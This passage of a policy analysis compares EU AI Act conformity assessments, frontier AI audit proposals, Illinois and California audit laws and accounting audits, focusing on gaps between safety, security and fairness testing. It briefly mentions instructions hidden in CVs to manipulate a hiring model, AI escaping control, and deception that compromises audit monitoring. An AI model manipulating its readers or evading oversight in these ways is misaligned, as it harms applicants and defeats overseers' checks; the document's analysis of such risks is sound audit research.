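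No party other than the provider may receive or access the sensitive data. This makes it difficult to hire an outside fairness tester, and it is unclear whether a firm testing on the provider's behalf counts as another party. A provider could keep the only copy of the data and give outside fairness and security testers their results broken down by group.

The provider must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Suppose a provider corrects a bias in March, deletes the data and repairs a security weakness in June. If the repair brings the bias back, the provider no longer has the data it used to find the bias.

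The July 2026 amendments extended this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI. They may use it to look for harmful bias, but it does not require them to.

The people writing the Act's technical standards have not tried to make the rule more precise. James Davenport, who chairs the European working group responsible for the data standard, explained in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* that the group left the rule out because it is a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and because nobody on the committee knew how to standardise words like "strictly necessary".

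### Three routes and who judges bias

Article 43 determines who checks the provider's work. The simplest route is internal control, set out in Annex VI. A guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), reproduces its three steps:

1. The provider checks that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, complies with the Act.
2. It examines its technical file to see whether the AI system meets the requirements.
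3. It checks that the way it developed the system, and its plans for monitoring it after sale, match the file.

Nobody outside the company takes part, and the Act does not require the staff who judge bias to have any particular training in fairness.

Under Annex VII, a notified body (an outside organisation that an EU state has designated for this work) examines the quality management system and the technical file. It can look at the training and test data, demand more evidence and run its own tests if it finds the provider's tests inadequate. It keeps auditing the quality management system after the sale. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, point out that Annex VI has no equivalent to these later audits.

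The third route is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety law. The provider follows the usual procedure for the product, and the assessor adds the AI Act's requirements to it.

| Route | Systems | Who judges bias | Expertise the Act requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control (Annex VI) | Hiring, education and most other Annex III uses | The provider's staff | No specific qualification |
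| Notified body (Annex VII) | Biometric systems, unless the provider fully applies official standards and chooses Annex VI | The notified body | Knowledge of the relevant AI, of data and of the Act's requirements |
| Product law | Medical devices, lifts and other regulated products | Usually the product's notified body | Product expertise, plus the same knowledge of AI and data |

The Act requires providers to examine their data for bias, so a notified body needs people who can judge whether this has been done properly. But the body's official designation doesn't show how much those people know about it. The July 2026 amendments introduced 22 codes for the systems a notified body may assess: 11 for product laws, three for biometric uses and eight for types of technology, such as AI that processes images. No code covers skill in fairness or security testing.

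Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, consider the existing requirements for notified bodies well suited to the Act because these bodies must be competent to assess both a technical system and the organisation behind it. That competence doesn't guarantee that a notified body knows how to choose between statistical parity and equal opportunity, or when a difference between groups is lawful.

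### A hiring tool's route

Annex III covers employment, so the provider of a hiring tool has to use internal control. It can't choose a notified body for the official assessment, but it may pay outside testers for evidence to put in its file.

A provider can avoid the procedure if its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider decides this itself and has to document the decision. But systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption, which would rule out most tools that score applicants. An employer in New York can be exempt if it gives the tool's score less weight, but that would not help under the EU Act, which classifies a tool by its intended purpose.

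The vendor of the fictional hiring model couldn't honestly sign the declaration until it fixed the hidden-text weakness, because Article 15 requires resistance to this kind of manipulation.

The audit's other results are harder to judge. The vendor has to decide for itself whether a possible rate of one false accusation per 1,000 applicants is acceptable. The Act also doesn't specify whether a vendor has to test the 14 combinations of sex and ethnicity that the auditors left out, so one vendor could compare only men and women, another could pay to compare all 14 groups, and both could sign the same declaration.

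Outsiders would then see little of the evidence. Vendors have to put the instructions for use in a public EU database, and these instructions may include some results for particular groups. The technical file stays with the vendor unless an authority asks for it.

Under Article 43, a tool that the vendor changes after it goes on sale needs a new assessment if the change is a "substantial modification", which generally means an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the tool's purpose. A vendor can't tell whether a security repair has affected fairness without retesting fairness, so in practice it has to do part of the new assessment to find out whether one is required.

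### An insulin pump's route

AESIA uses a smart insulin pump as one of its two main examples. If AI in the pump decides how much insulin to deliver, an error could kill the patient. EU device law requires a notified body to check such pumps, which makes the AI high-risk under the AI Act.

The manufacturer submits one file on the pump and its AI. The notified body reviews the clinical evidence and the device's safety under medical device law, then checks the AI against the AI Act's requirements on risk, data, accuracy and security. If the body finds that the training data don't meet those requirements, the manufacturer has to retrain the AI before applying again. Once the device meets the requirements of both laws, the manufacturer signs a single declaration covering both.

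This assessor is well placed to notice a bias that injures people, but the manufacturer's choice of threshold could hide one. Suppose the pump lets blood sugar fall dangerously low on one night in 1,000 for adults, who are 90% of its users, and on one night in 100 for users under 18. The average rate is:

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019

If the manufacturer has set a limit of 0.002, the pump passes, although children and teenagers face five times the permitted rate. Article 9 doesn't specify whether a threshold applies to the average user or to every group, but it requires providers to consider the effects on people under 18 and, where appropriate, on other vulnerable groups. The notified body would therefore have grounds to ask for separate figures, but less clear grounds to ask for a comparison of adults by ethnicity.

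Jacobs and colleagues found that most custom-made medical devices need no outside check, even those in high-risk medical classes. The AI in them therefore doesn't count as high-risk under the AI Act and is exempt from all the requirements for high-risk systems. Jacobs and colleagues call this a failure of legislative design that needs urgent correction.

The European Commission may also remove some duplicated requirements. It has until August 2027 to specify where product law already protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act does. Device law has long dealt with physical safety, so the Commission could probably justify removing safety requirements more easily than bias requirements. If it removed safety requirements, the pump's AI assessment would focus more on fairness.

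### Dates, standards and notified bodies in late 2026

High-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI in regulated products. The European Union postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including hiring tools.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including insulin pumps.
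- 2 August 2030 for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

Other systems already on the market when the rules start to apply to them are exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor could therefore keep selling the same hiring model to private employers after December 2027 without an assessment. If the model turned out to be biased, the vendor would have a reason to avoid a redesign that might fix it, because a significant change would bring the model under the rules.

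Harmonised standards are meant to fill in what the Act leaves open. The Commission requests them from European standards organisations, and a provider that follows one listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. A certificate for a general AI management system doesn't create this presumption.

The standards organisations are drafting separate standards for different parts of the assessment, including prEN 18228 on risk management, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, prEN 18283 on bias and prEN 18284 on the quality of datasets. This lets specialists write more precise rules, but a provider could follow each standard correctly and still not notice that a measure from one undermines a measure from another. The amendments call for new standards to help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together, but these would not address conflicts between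 security and fairness.

The Commission had proposed a start date that depended on whether standards and other compliance tools were available. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the Parliament and the member states' governments both rejected this in favour of fixed dates. The rules may therefore start to apply before all the standards are finished.

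Without official standards, a hiring-tool vendor would still assess itself, with less guidance, but a provider of biometric systems could not. It can use internal control, the Act's form of self-assessment, only if it fully applies those standards. This could affect AESIA's second example, a system that records attendance at work by biometric recognition. It would not if the system only confirms that people are who they claim to be, because the Act's biometric category excludes such systems.

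More providers would then need notified bodies, the organisations designated to assess conformity, and these are not ready either. The European Commission cited delays in designating them when it proposed the amendments in November 2025. The amending regulation again describes the national arrangements as delayed, and it doesn't state how many notified bodies have been designated under the AI Act.

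Notified bodies for medical devices and other products can temporarily assess AI under their existing designations, if national authorities have already checked their independence and competence in AI. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for products begin to apply. National authorities may therefore receive many applications just as manufacturers are looking for assessors.

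### Does a product-safety procedure suit fundamental rights?

Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou (2025) note in *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* that the EU first conceived the Act as product-safety legislation. Jacobs and colleagues argue that procedures designed to catch manufacturing faults are not necessarily suited to finding threats to fundamental rights. A lift inspector can check a sample lift and expect the next one to behave the same way, but an AI system may become more biased as it learns from the results of its use, which a single inspection before sale would miss.

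They therefore wanted every product route to include a check of the AI system itself and a check of the company's quality management, including how it monitors the system after sale. The Act as adopted in 2024 required the second check only if the product's own law did. The Commission's proposal would have added the second check but removed the guarantee of the first. The final amendments, adopted after Jacobs and colleagues finished their article, require both, which largely answers this part of the criticism.

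The idea of acceptable risk presents a more basic difficulty. A lift maker can estimate how often the brakes will fail and argue that the rate is low enough, but a low rate doesn't settle whether discrimination is lawful. If a hiring tool rejects qualified disabled applicants twice as often as others, a court will want to know whether the employer can justify the difference, even if the tool has rejected only a few disabled people. Rejected applicants may also never find out what happened to them, whereas victims of a brake failure usually know that something went wrong.

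Supporters of a single assessment can reply that it forces providers to face trade-offs. Article 9 requires them to consider how measures taken under different requirements affect one another, and to find "an appropriate balance". If adversarial training makes a hiring model harder to manipulate but less accurate for some applicants, a separate security report will record only the improvement. A single file contains both results, and the provider should explain why it accepted the loss of accuracy.

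This reply is more convincing if someone independent reads the file. A notified body can ask the manufacturer of an insulin pump why it accepted worse results for teenagers, but the vendor of a hiring tool assesses itself and can approve its own vague paragraph about balance before it starts selling. The Act relies on self-assessment for many of the systems where discrimination is a central concern, and requires outside checks more often where the main danger is physical injury.

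Outsiders can still intervene later. National bodies that enforce equality law can obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale. But they need a reason to ask, and as in New York, applicants may not know enough to complain. The Commission can also require notified bodies to assess hiring tools and other Annex III systems in future. It must first consider how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

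### The work that other assessments take over

Some deployers must do part of the fairness work. Article 27 requires them to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using certain high-risk systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could cause those groups, who will supervise it and what they will do if something goes wrong.

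The Act's single conformity assessment covers matters that a vendor can't know in advance, such as the cut-off score each employer will use. A tool that looks fair when the cut-off is the median score, as in New York's audits, can be much less fair at a higher cut-off.

But Article 27 mostly covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organizations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that uses a tool to hire nurses has to make the assessment, but a supermarket chain hiring cashiers with the same tool generally does not. The hospital has to describe the risks but doesn't necessarily have to measure selection rates. The July 2026 amendments allow deployers to reuse parts of their data protection assessments, which saves work but could encourage them to concentrate on privacy.

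The AI Act treats an AI system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 EU law on the security of software and connected devices. This applies only to the extent that the provider's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers the Article 15 requirements. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for hiring tools start to apply.

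This division could improve security testing, because a law about the whole software product gives testers a clearer reason to examine logins and servers than an article about AI does. The flaws in McDonald's hiring website were in those parts. But a team that knows ordinary software security may not think of instructions hidden in a CV. The provider has to make sure its declaration also covers attacks on the AI.

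The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply to medical devices, so the insulin pump's notified body continues to judge security along with everything else. A hiring tool sold as software, by contrast, could have its security evidence in one declaration, its bias evidence in another file and, for some deployers, a rights assessment in a third, with nobody required to read all three together.

### From legal articles to tests

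Several organisations have tried to turn the Act's broad wording into practical checks. *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, divides the article into yes-or-no questions and questions that need judgement. The yes-or-no questions include whether a provider has documented its error rates and whether it has evidence from security tests, so a provider could get a "yes" for a report full of failed security tests. The questions that need judgement include whether the accuracy thresholds suit the intended use and whether the security measures are strong enough.

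AESIA's guide was based on a Spanish pilot in which companies and authorities worked through the Act together. It is not binding and mainly helps providers find the right conformity assessment route and the documents they need. The December 2025 version reproduces the old rule for products, so a pump manufacturer that relied on it would not learn that the notified body must now assess its quality management system under the AI Act as well.

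The most detailed attempt, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025), comes from research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden. It groups the Act's obligations under 11 headings and lists ways to verify each one. It distinguishes controls, which check documents and procedures, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. It also records whether each method applies to the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product.

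Robustness and safety share a heading that lists seven methods. Five are tests, including stress testing, red teaming and checking how the system performs when its data change. Fairness has a separate heading that lists five methods, two of them tests. One checks for groups that are missing or under-represented in the data, and the other applies fairness metrics to protected groups. The other three methods are controls on sampling, accessibility and the involvement of affected people.

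The scheme lists encryption and access control under a third heading, privacy, so an assessor would have to combine two parts of it to get a full picture of security. None of the listed methods requires breaking down attack results by group, so an assessor could complete every item and still miss that a model is easier to attack through inputs from a minority group.

Many of the methods also check that a test took place rather than what it found. For fairness, the assessor verifies that the provider has applied metrics across protected groups. A hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.40 could pass this check because the provider calculated the ratio. Buscemi and colleagues don't intend their list to be prescriptive or exhaustive, and they expect it to change as official standards appear.

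The scheme was tried on a system that the Swedish truck maker Scania is testing, which uses AI to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. The system is suitable for assessing safety and security together, since an undetected attack could make a truck dangerous. But it analyses network traffic rather than people, so it offers little chance to try the fairness tests. Vehicles are also outside the Act's current assessment routes, because the EU plans to add AI requirements to vehicle law instead.

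Until the standards are ready, a provider that wants a fairness test its system can fail has to set the pass threshold and minimum sample size itself. For the hiring model, it could require an impact ratio of at least 0.80 between men and women, measured on at least 385 of each. To comply with Article 9, it would have to write down both requirements before running the test.

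## Frontier AI audits that join safety and security

The EU's conformity assessments apply to products with a stated use, such as hiring tools. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, have no single use, and the same model can write software, answer medical questions and screen CVs. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several schemes for checking the companies that develop these models. These usually combine safety and security, but it is often unclear whether they cover fairness.

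In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims. The auditors would also compare the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. The proposal covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Its 48 authors don't all endorse every part, and some work for organisations that could gain from more auditing because they test or insure AI.

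### Four categories of risk

An audit of this kind would cover at least four categories:

- Intentional misuse: someone uses the model for a cyberattack, a biological weapon or fraud, for example.
- Unintended system behaviour: the system does something its developers and users did not intend, such as permanently deleting critical files.
- Information security: someone steals or tampers with the model, research or customers' data.
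- Emergent social phenomena: people come to harm through their interaction with AI, for instance by becoming emotionally dependent on it.

Testing information security is security testing in the traditional sense, while testing for unintended behaviour and social harms is safety testing. Testing for misuse is both, because testers have to attack the model's safeguards to find out whether it could help someone injure other people.

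Brundage and colleagues checked the categories against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. The categories covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car incidents, and those that did not cause very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book.

This check is less informative about fairness. Rejected job applicants seldom learn that a model treated them unfairly, so a database of reported incidents probably undercounts such cases.

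### Why the audit covers the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a developer's models, its computing hardware and the way it makes decisions. Auditors who test only one part can make what the proposal calls an abstraction error, which means treating a result about that part as if it described the whole company. This can happen in four ways:

- The auditors test the company's best-known product and miss a riskier model that only its staff use.
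- The company changes a filter or a hidden instruction after the test.
- Components that are safe separately become dangerous when an AI agent combines them.
- The company protects its public service well but leaves the model's files easy to steal.

The risk of theft is a strong reason to merge safety and security testing. Suppose a safety tester finds that a chatbot refuses 99.9% of requests for help with a weapon, and a security tester finds that an employee could copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Separately, the first finding looks excellent and the second looks like a threat to the company's trade secrets. Together, they show that the 99.9% figure may not apply to a stolen copy, because a thief can run it without the company's filters and retrain it to stop refusing.

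Separate auditors could notice this if they exchanged reports, but each report might be confidential. A safety auditor who never sees the security findings has no reason to qualify the refusal rate. Brundage and colleagues therefore want the lead auditor to see the security results even when a different firm produced them under its own contract.

Safety and security can also conflict during the audit. Safety testers learn more if they can inspect a model's internal workings, remove its safeguards and read internal risk assessments, but each extra person with that access increases the risk of a leak. The proposal's remedies include supervised work on company premises and secure computing environments. The British AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried a system that protects both the evaluator's tests and the developer's model, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

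### Four levels of assurance

A three-week audit can't support the same conclusions as a three-year one. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit's result. They describe their cost estimates, given below, as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests through the model's software interface and some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Undisclosed systems, differences between paperwork and practice, any deliberate concealment |
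| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internal workings, logs, internal documents and interviews with staff | About $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring or the hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

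At AAL-1, for example, auditors might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-3, they might report that the company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. Auditors mostly trust what the company tells them at AAL-1, but at AAL-4 they assume that it may be trying to deceive them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

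A higher assurance level makes conclusions about the four categories more reliable, but it doesn't add a category. An AAL-4 audit could rule out a secret training run without comparing how the model treats men and women. A buyer who sees only "very high assurance" could easily assume that the auditors had checked both.

The proposed audit report reduces this danger because it must name the risk categories the auditors assessed and explain any exclusions. It would help more if auditors also had to list important risks outside the four categories. Otherwise, an auditor who has tested all four can fill in the scope section correctly without mentioning discrimination.

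### One lead auditor and several specialists

Few organisations have experts in biological weapons, network security, AI behaviour and corporate governance. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialist subcontractors, or that several organisations could form a consortium. For example, a large accounting firm could manage the audit while a security company tries to break into the developer's network and a research group tests the model.

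The lead auditor would take responsibility for the scope, tests, conclusions and report. This would address the unclear accountability that Davis and colleagues found in their review of AI audits. The arrangement could still fail if the lead auditor signs conclusions without understanding the specialists' work. Brundage and colleagues also recognise that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor with a conflict of interest, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings.

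This proposal has one accountable lead, one report and one overall conclusion, though the teams, contracts and tests can be separate. In its sample conclusion, the auditors agree with the company that its models currently pose a low risk. The proposal has no formula for combining results across the four categories, so readers would need the separate findings to see whether a serious security weakness had affected that judgement.

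The proposal doesn't require a consortium to include a fairness specialist, though one could easily do so. Under the proposal, auditors should have expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. The suggested specialist qualifications are in capability evaluation, alignment (making AI systems pursue the intended goals), control, information security, cybersecurity and biosecurity.

### Where discrimination and bias appear

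The main text of *Frontier AI Auditing* never mentions discrimination against groups of people. Brundage and colleagues use "bias" only for distorted audit results, such as those from an auditor who wants to keep a client. They mostly use "fairness" to mean fair procedures for the company being audited, such as a chance to correct factual errors.

Brundage and colleagues mention fairness as a property of an AI system only once, in a passage about zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical methods for proving a statement about secret data without revealing the data. A company might use one to prove that a confidential model meets a particular fairness measure. The passage mentions research on such proofs for privacy, fairness and calibration, but Brundage and colleagues don't propose a fairness measure for auditors to use.

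An auditor could still test for discrimination by interpreting unintended behaviour broadly. That category includes errors that harm other people because a system performs unreliably, and a model that wrongly scores women's CVs lower might qualify. But the fuller definition emphasises large-scale harm and highly consequential accidents, and none of its examples is about unequal treatment. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about whether to test for discrimination.

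Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing developers first, because a safer and more secure model improves many products built on it. They expect separate assessments of how AI behaves in particular high-risk settings and industries. They do not argue specifically for leaving fairness out, and they say that people could accept their general vision but prefer a different list of risks.

A frontier AI audit can reasonably leave fairness questions that depend on an employer's deployment choices to other assessments, but some unfairness starts in the model. If a model associates engineering with men, every recruitment tool built on it may inherit that association, so a fix by the developer could help many employers at once.

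The proposal also says that an audit of a company using a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. If this applies to fairness, the auditor of a hiring tool will need fairness evidence from the model's developer, and a frontier audit limited to the four categories may not contain that evidence.

### Illinois requires audits for catastrophic risks

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, an explainer from the law firm Skadden (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits will be annual and start in 2028.

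The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", a term the act limits to risks that meet two conditions.

The first condition is that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The second is that the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

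Suppose a model used by many employers unfairly rejects 200,000 applicants, costing each of them $10,000 in wages, or $2 billion in total. Even if a court treated lost wages as lost property and all the rejections as one incident, the case would not meet the second condition, because biased scoring is not on the list. Other laws may forbid the discrimination, but the auditor would not have to look for it.

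The Act's security coverage is also narrow. A developer must describe how it protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering, but the Act has no similar requirement for users' conversations or job applications. A flaw like the one in McDonald's hiring website could expose millions of people's records without creating a catastrophic risk.

The auditor's main task is to judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, including whether it has followed its own framework. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls. The Illinois General Assembly did not prescribe particular attacks or a minimum number of tests, so an auditor might approve a weak framework that the developer followed faithfully. The audit firm must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety, but the Act doesn't name security or fairness expertise separately.

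Developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. They may require auditors to read sensitive material on company premises and bar them from taking notes or making copies. These restrictions protect trade secrets and security, but they could make it harder for a second specialist to check the first one's conclusions.

### California leaves the harms open

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). One creates a status for expert auditors called independent verification organizations, and the other creates a register of auditors.

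The scope of the first law changed as it was drafted, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An early draft named cybersecurity, weapons threats, harmful persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape. A later draft defined audits by requirements for "safety, efficacy, reliability, or security". The final version drops both lists and covers "the risks posed by an AI system or model" without naming specific harms.

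This wording could cover discrimination but doesn't require anyone to test for it. A state agency has until January 2028 to develop criteria for choosing the organisations. It must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It may consult consumer, labour and civil society groups, but the law does not guarantee fairness specialists a place in the working groups.

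The law also doesn't require any company to be audited. Under earlier drafts, certification would have helped a company defend itself in court, in one version by creating a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. In the final version, an audit that follows the identified standards is relevant evidence but not conclusive. A company therefore has less to gain from a narrow certificate than under the earlier drafts.

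The register law, CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit would therefore include fairness if a discrimination law required the controls, but not if a law on catastrophic risk did.

From 2029, auditors must register to do this work, and a team must collectively have the expertise the audit's subject requires. A biosecurity expert and a network engineer could properly sign off on a discrimination audit only if someone on the team understood discrimination.

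The auditor also has to list anything within the audit's scope that the team did not assess. If an audit was meant to cover safety, security and fairness but included no fairness test, the auditor would have to list fairness as not assessed. This rule would not apply if the client had kept fairness out of the contract. The auditor has to give the report to the client, but the law doesn't require either of them to publish it.

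California deals with bias more directly when it buys AI. Fox-Sowell reports that companies seeking state contracts have to address bias, civil rights violations and harmful content. A developer could therefore face questions about bias from the state as a customer, but not from an auditor hired to check its controls for catastrophic risk.

### Fundamental rights in the EU's code of practice

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) has a Safety and Security chapter for developers of the most capable models, which the AI Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Developers that sign it must always assess four risks: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also protect their models from theft.

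Discrimination is not one of the four, but developers must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. EU law treats freedom from discrimination as one of these rights. A developer that found its model systematically giving women worse medical advice across Europe would have reason to assess this as a systemic risk.

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread widely. A developer could argue that stereotyping does not qualify because much weaker models also stereotype people. A regulator could reply that a more capable model is used in more decisions and can do much more damage.

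Brundage and colleagues rate the code as fully covering misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covering emergent social phenomena. Their scheme has no separate category for discrimination, so the rating doesn't measure how well the code covers it.

| Scheme | Safety | Security | Unequal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms | Theft of or tampering with models and data | No separate category |
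| Illinois law | Catastrophic risks only | Mainly protection of unreleased model weights | Outside the definition of catastrophic risk |
| California laws | Depends on the audit and the state law behind it | Depends on the audit and the state law behind it | Depends on the audit and the state law behind it |
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Four named risks and other systemic risks | Protection of models from theft | Only if it counts as a systemic risk |

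### The British institute drops bias

The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and promised that it would explore risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to humanity losing control of AI. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The minister said the institute's work would continue as before, but the public description of its job had become narrower. A developer whose model passes the institute's tests on weapons and hacking can't present the result as evidence that the model treats people equally.

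After its remit was narrowed, the institute still took part in the international tests of AI agents, whose results in nine languages are also relevant to fairness. An institute focused on security can produce such data, but someone else may have to compare the results between groups.

### The Center for Democracy and Technology's warning

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) against rushing into outside assessment without deciding what it is for. It fears that a badly designed system could overlook the main ways risks arise, "neglect the AI harms that most impact people", or protect companies more than the public.

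The Center cites New York City's law on hiring tools as an example of a badly chosen scope, which it considers too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. That law is entirely about bias, so adding the word "fairness" to a frontier audit would not resolve the Center's concern. Lawmakers would also have to decide which systems the audit covers and what companies must do with the results.

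A companion article, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), identifies eight factors that outside assessment needs to be effective. The Center expects outside assessors to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. The article also describes obstacles: evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

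That disagreement directly affects audits of frontier models. Illinois lawmakers gave priority to rare events that could kill many people, while the Center asks policymakers not to forget more common harms. An auditor can measure how a model behaves, but can't determine from test results whether a small chance of a disaster deserves more attention than unfair decisions that are already happening.

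### How strong is the case for a narrow audit?

Supporters of a narrow frontier audit can point to a shortage of experts. Brundage and colleagues note that many specialists own shares in the companies they would audit, and that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. If only a few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, they should not spend their time checking whether a model scores CVs fairly.

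A fairness specialist would usually be a different person from the weapons expert, however, so adding one to a consortium need not take up the weapons expert's time. It would use some of the budget and the lead auditor's attention. These demands matter most in an AAL-1 audit that lasts only a few weeks.

The severity of the risks is a better argument for doing safety and security tests first. A company can change an unfair hiring tool, although this doesn't undo the harm to people already rejected. It can't recall a stolen model or undo a deadly attack. This argument justifies doing fairness tests later, but not skipping them.

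The hardest problem is that a general model's fairness depends on how people use it. An employer can change the instructions, the cut-off score or the list of qualifications, and each change may help one group and harm another. Even a small change in wording can matter, as with the chatbot request for "ECE" projects. A frontier auditor could therefore test ten hiring prompts and still learn little about how fairly the model would treat applicants under a different prompt.

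Safety and security results also depend on use. A new tool or a weaker filter can make a harmless model dangerous. Brundage and colleagues address this by having auditors state the conditions under which a result is valid, watch for changes and retest when necessary. Auditors could treat fairness results the same way. The developer also runs some products itself, such as a public chatbot, so it can't leave assessing them to another company.

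Relying on later assessments works only if someone carries them out. New York's law doesn't cover employers that give a score less weight than the law specifies, and most private employers don't have to do the EU's fundamental rights assessment. A frontier audit can't fill all these gaps, but it could give later auditors some useful evidence about the model.

Auditors could start with the tests they already run. Suppose they want to test whether a model refuses harmful requests as reliably in Telugu as in English. They would need about 432 requests in each language to detect a difference between refusal rates of 95% and 90%, using the same sample-size formula as for the hiring model. The same requests would provide evidence about safety, security and fairness.

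This approach does not work for very rare failures. To distinguish a failure rate of 0.01% in one language from 0.02% in another, the auditors would need about 235,000 requests in each language. If experts have to read the answers, they could not finish that test within a few weeks. The auditors could compare common failures between languages and state in the report that they did not compare rare ones.

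## Integrated audits in accounting and management systems

Since 2004, American accounting firms have examined large public companies' accounts and the controls behind them in a single engagement. Certifiers can also check a company against several management standards in one visit. Researchers have studied whether merging the accounting audits saves money or improves their quality. Economists have also run a randomised trial on a related problem, auditors' dependence on the companies they examine.

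### How accountants combine two audits

After accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess their company's internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors and fraud in the accounts. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to report on those controls too. Smaller companies and many newly listed ones are exempt from section 404(b), according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

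The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises these auditors, sets out the method in *AS 2201*. Auditors must design their tests of controls to support two opinions at once, one on the controls and one on the accounts.

Suppose a company requires a second manager to approve every payment above $10,000. The auditor picks 60 such payments at random and finds an approval for each. By the rule of three, staff probably skip the approval less than 5% of the time. This result supports a favorable opinion on the controls and also lets the auditor check fewer payments against invoices when examining the accounts.

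The auditor's opinions on the accounts and the controls can differ, because a company with poor controls may have correct accounts by luck. A single serious flaw, called a material weakness, makes the controls ineffective, however good the rest are. The auditor may publish both opinions in one report but has to reach each separately.

When accountants audit a company's financial controls and its financial statements together, they use the same threshold for how large an error must be to matter and the same list of accounts that deserve attention. AI auditors have no such common scale for safety, security and fairness. Accountants also have the advantage of belonging to one profession, so the person who tests the controls can usually understand the tests of the financial statements.

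Accountants have also long looked for honest mistakes and deliberate fraud together, much as a merged AI team would look for accidents and attacks. The PCAOB warns that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than error. But accountants don't compare results between groups of people in either of their audits, so their practice offers little guidance on adding fairness testing.

### What the second audit costs

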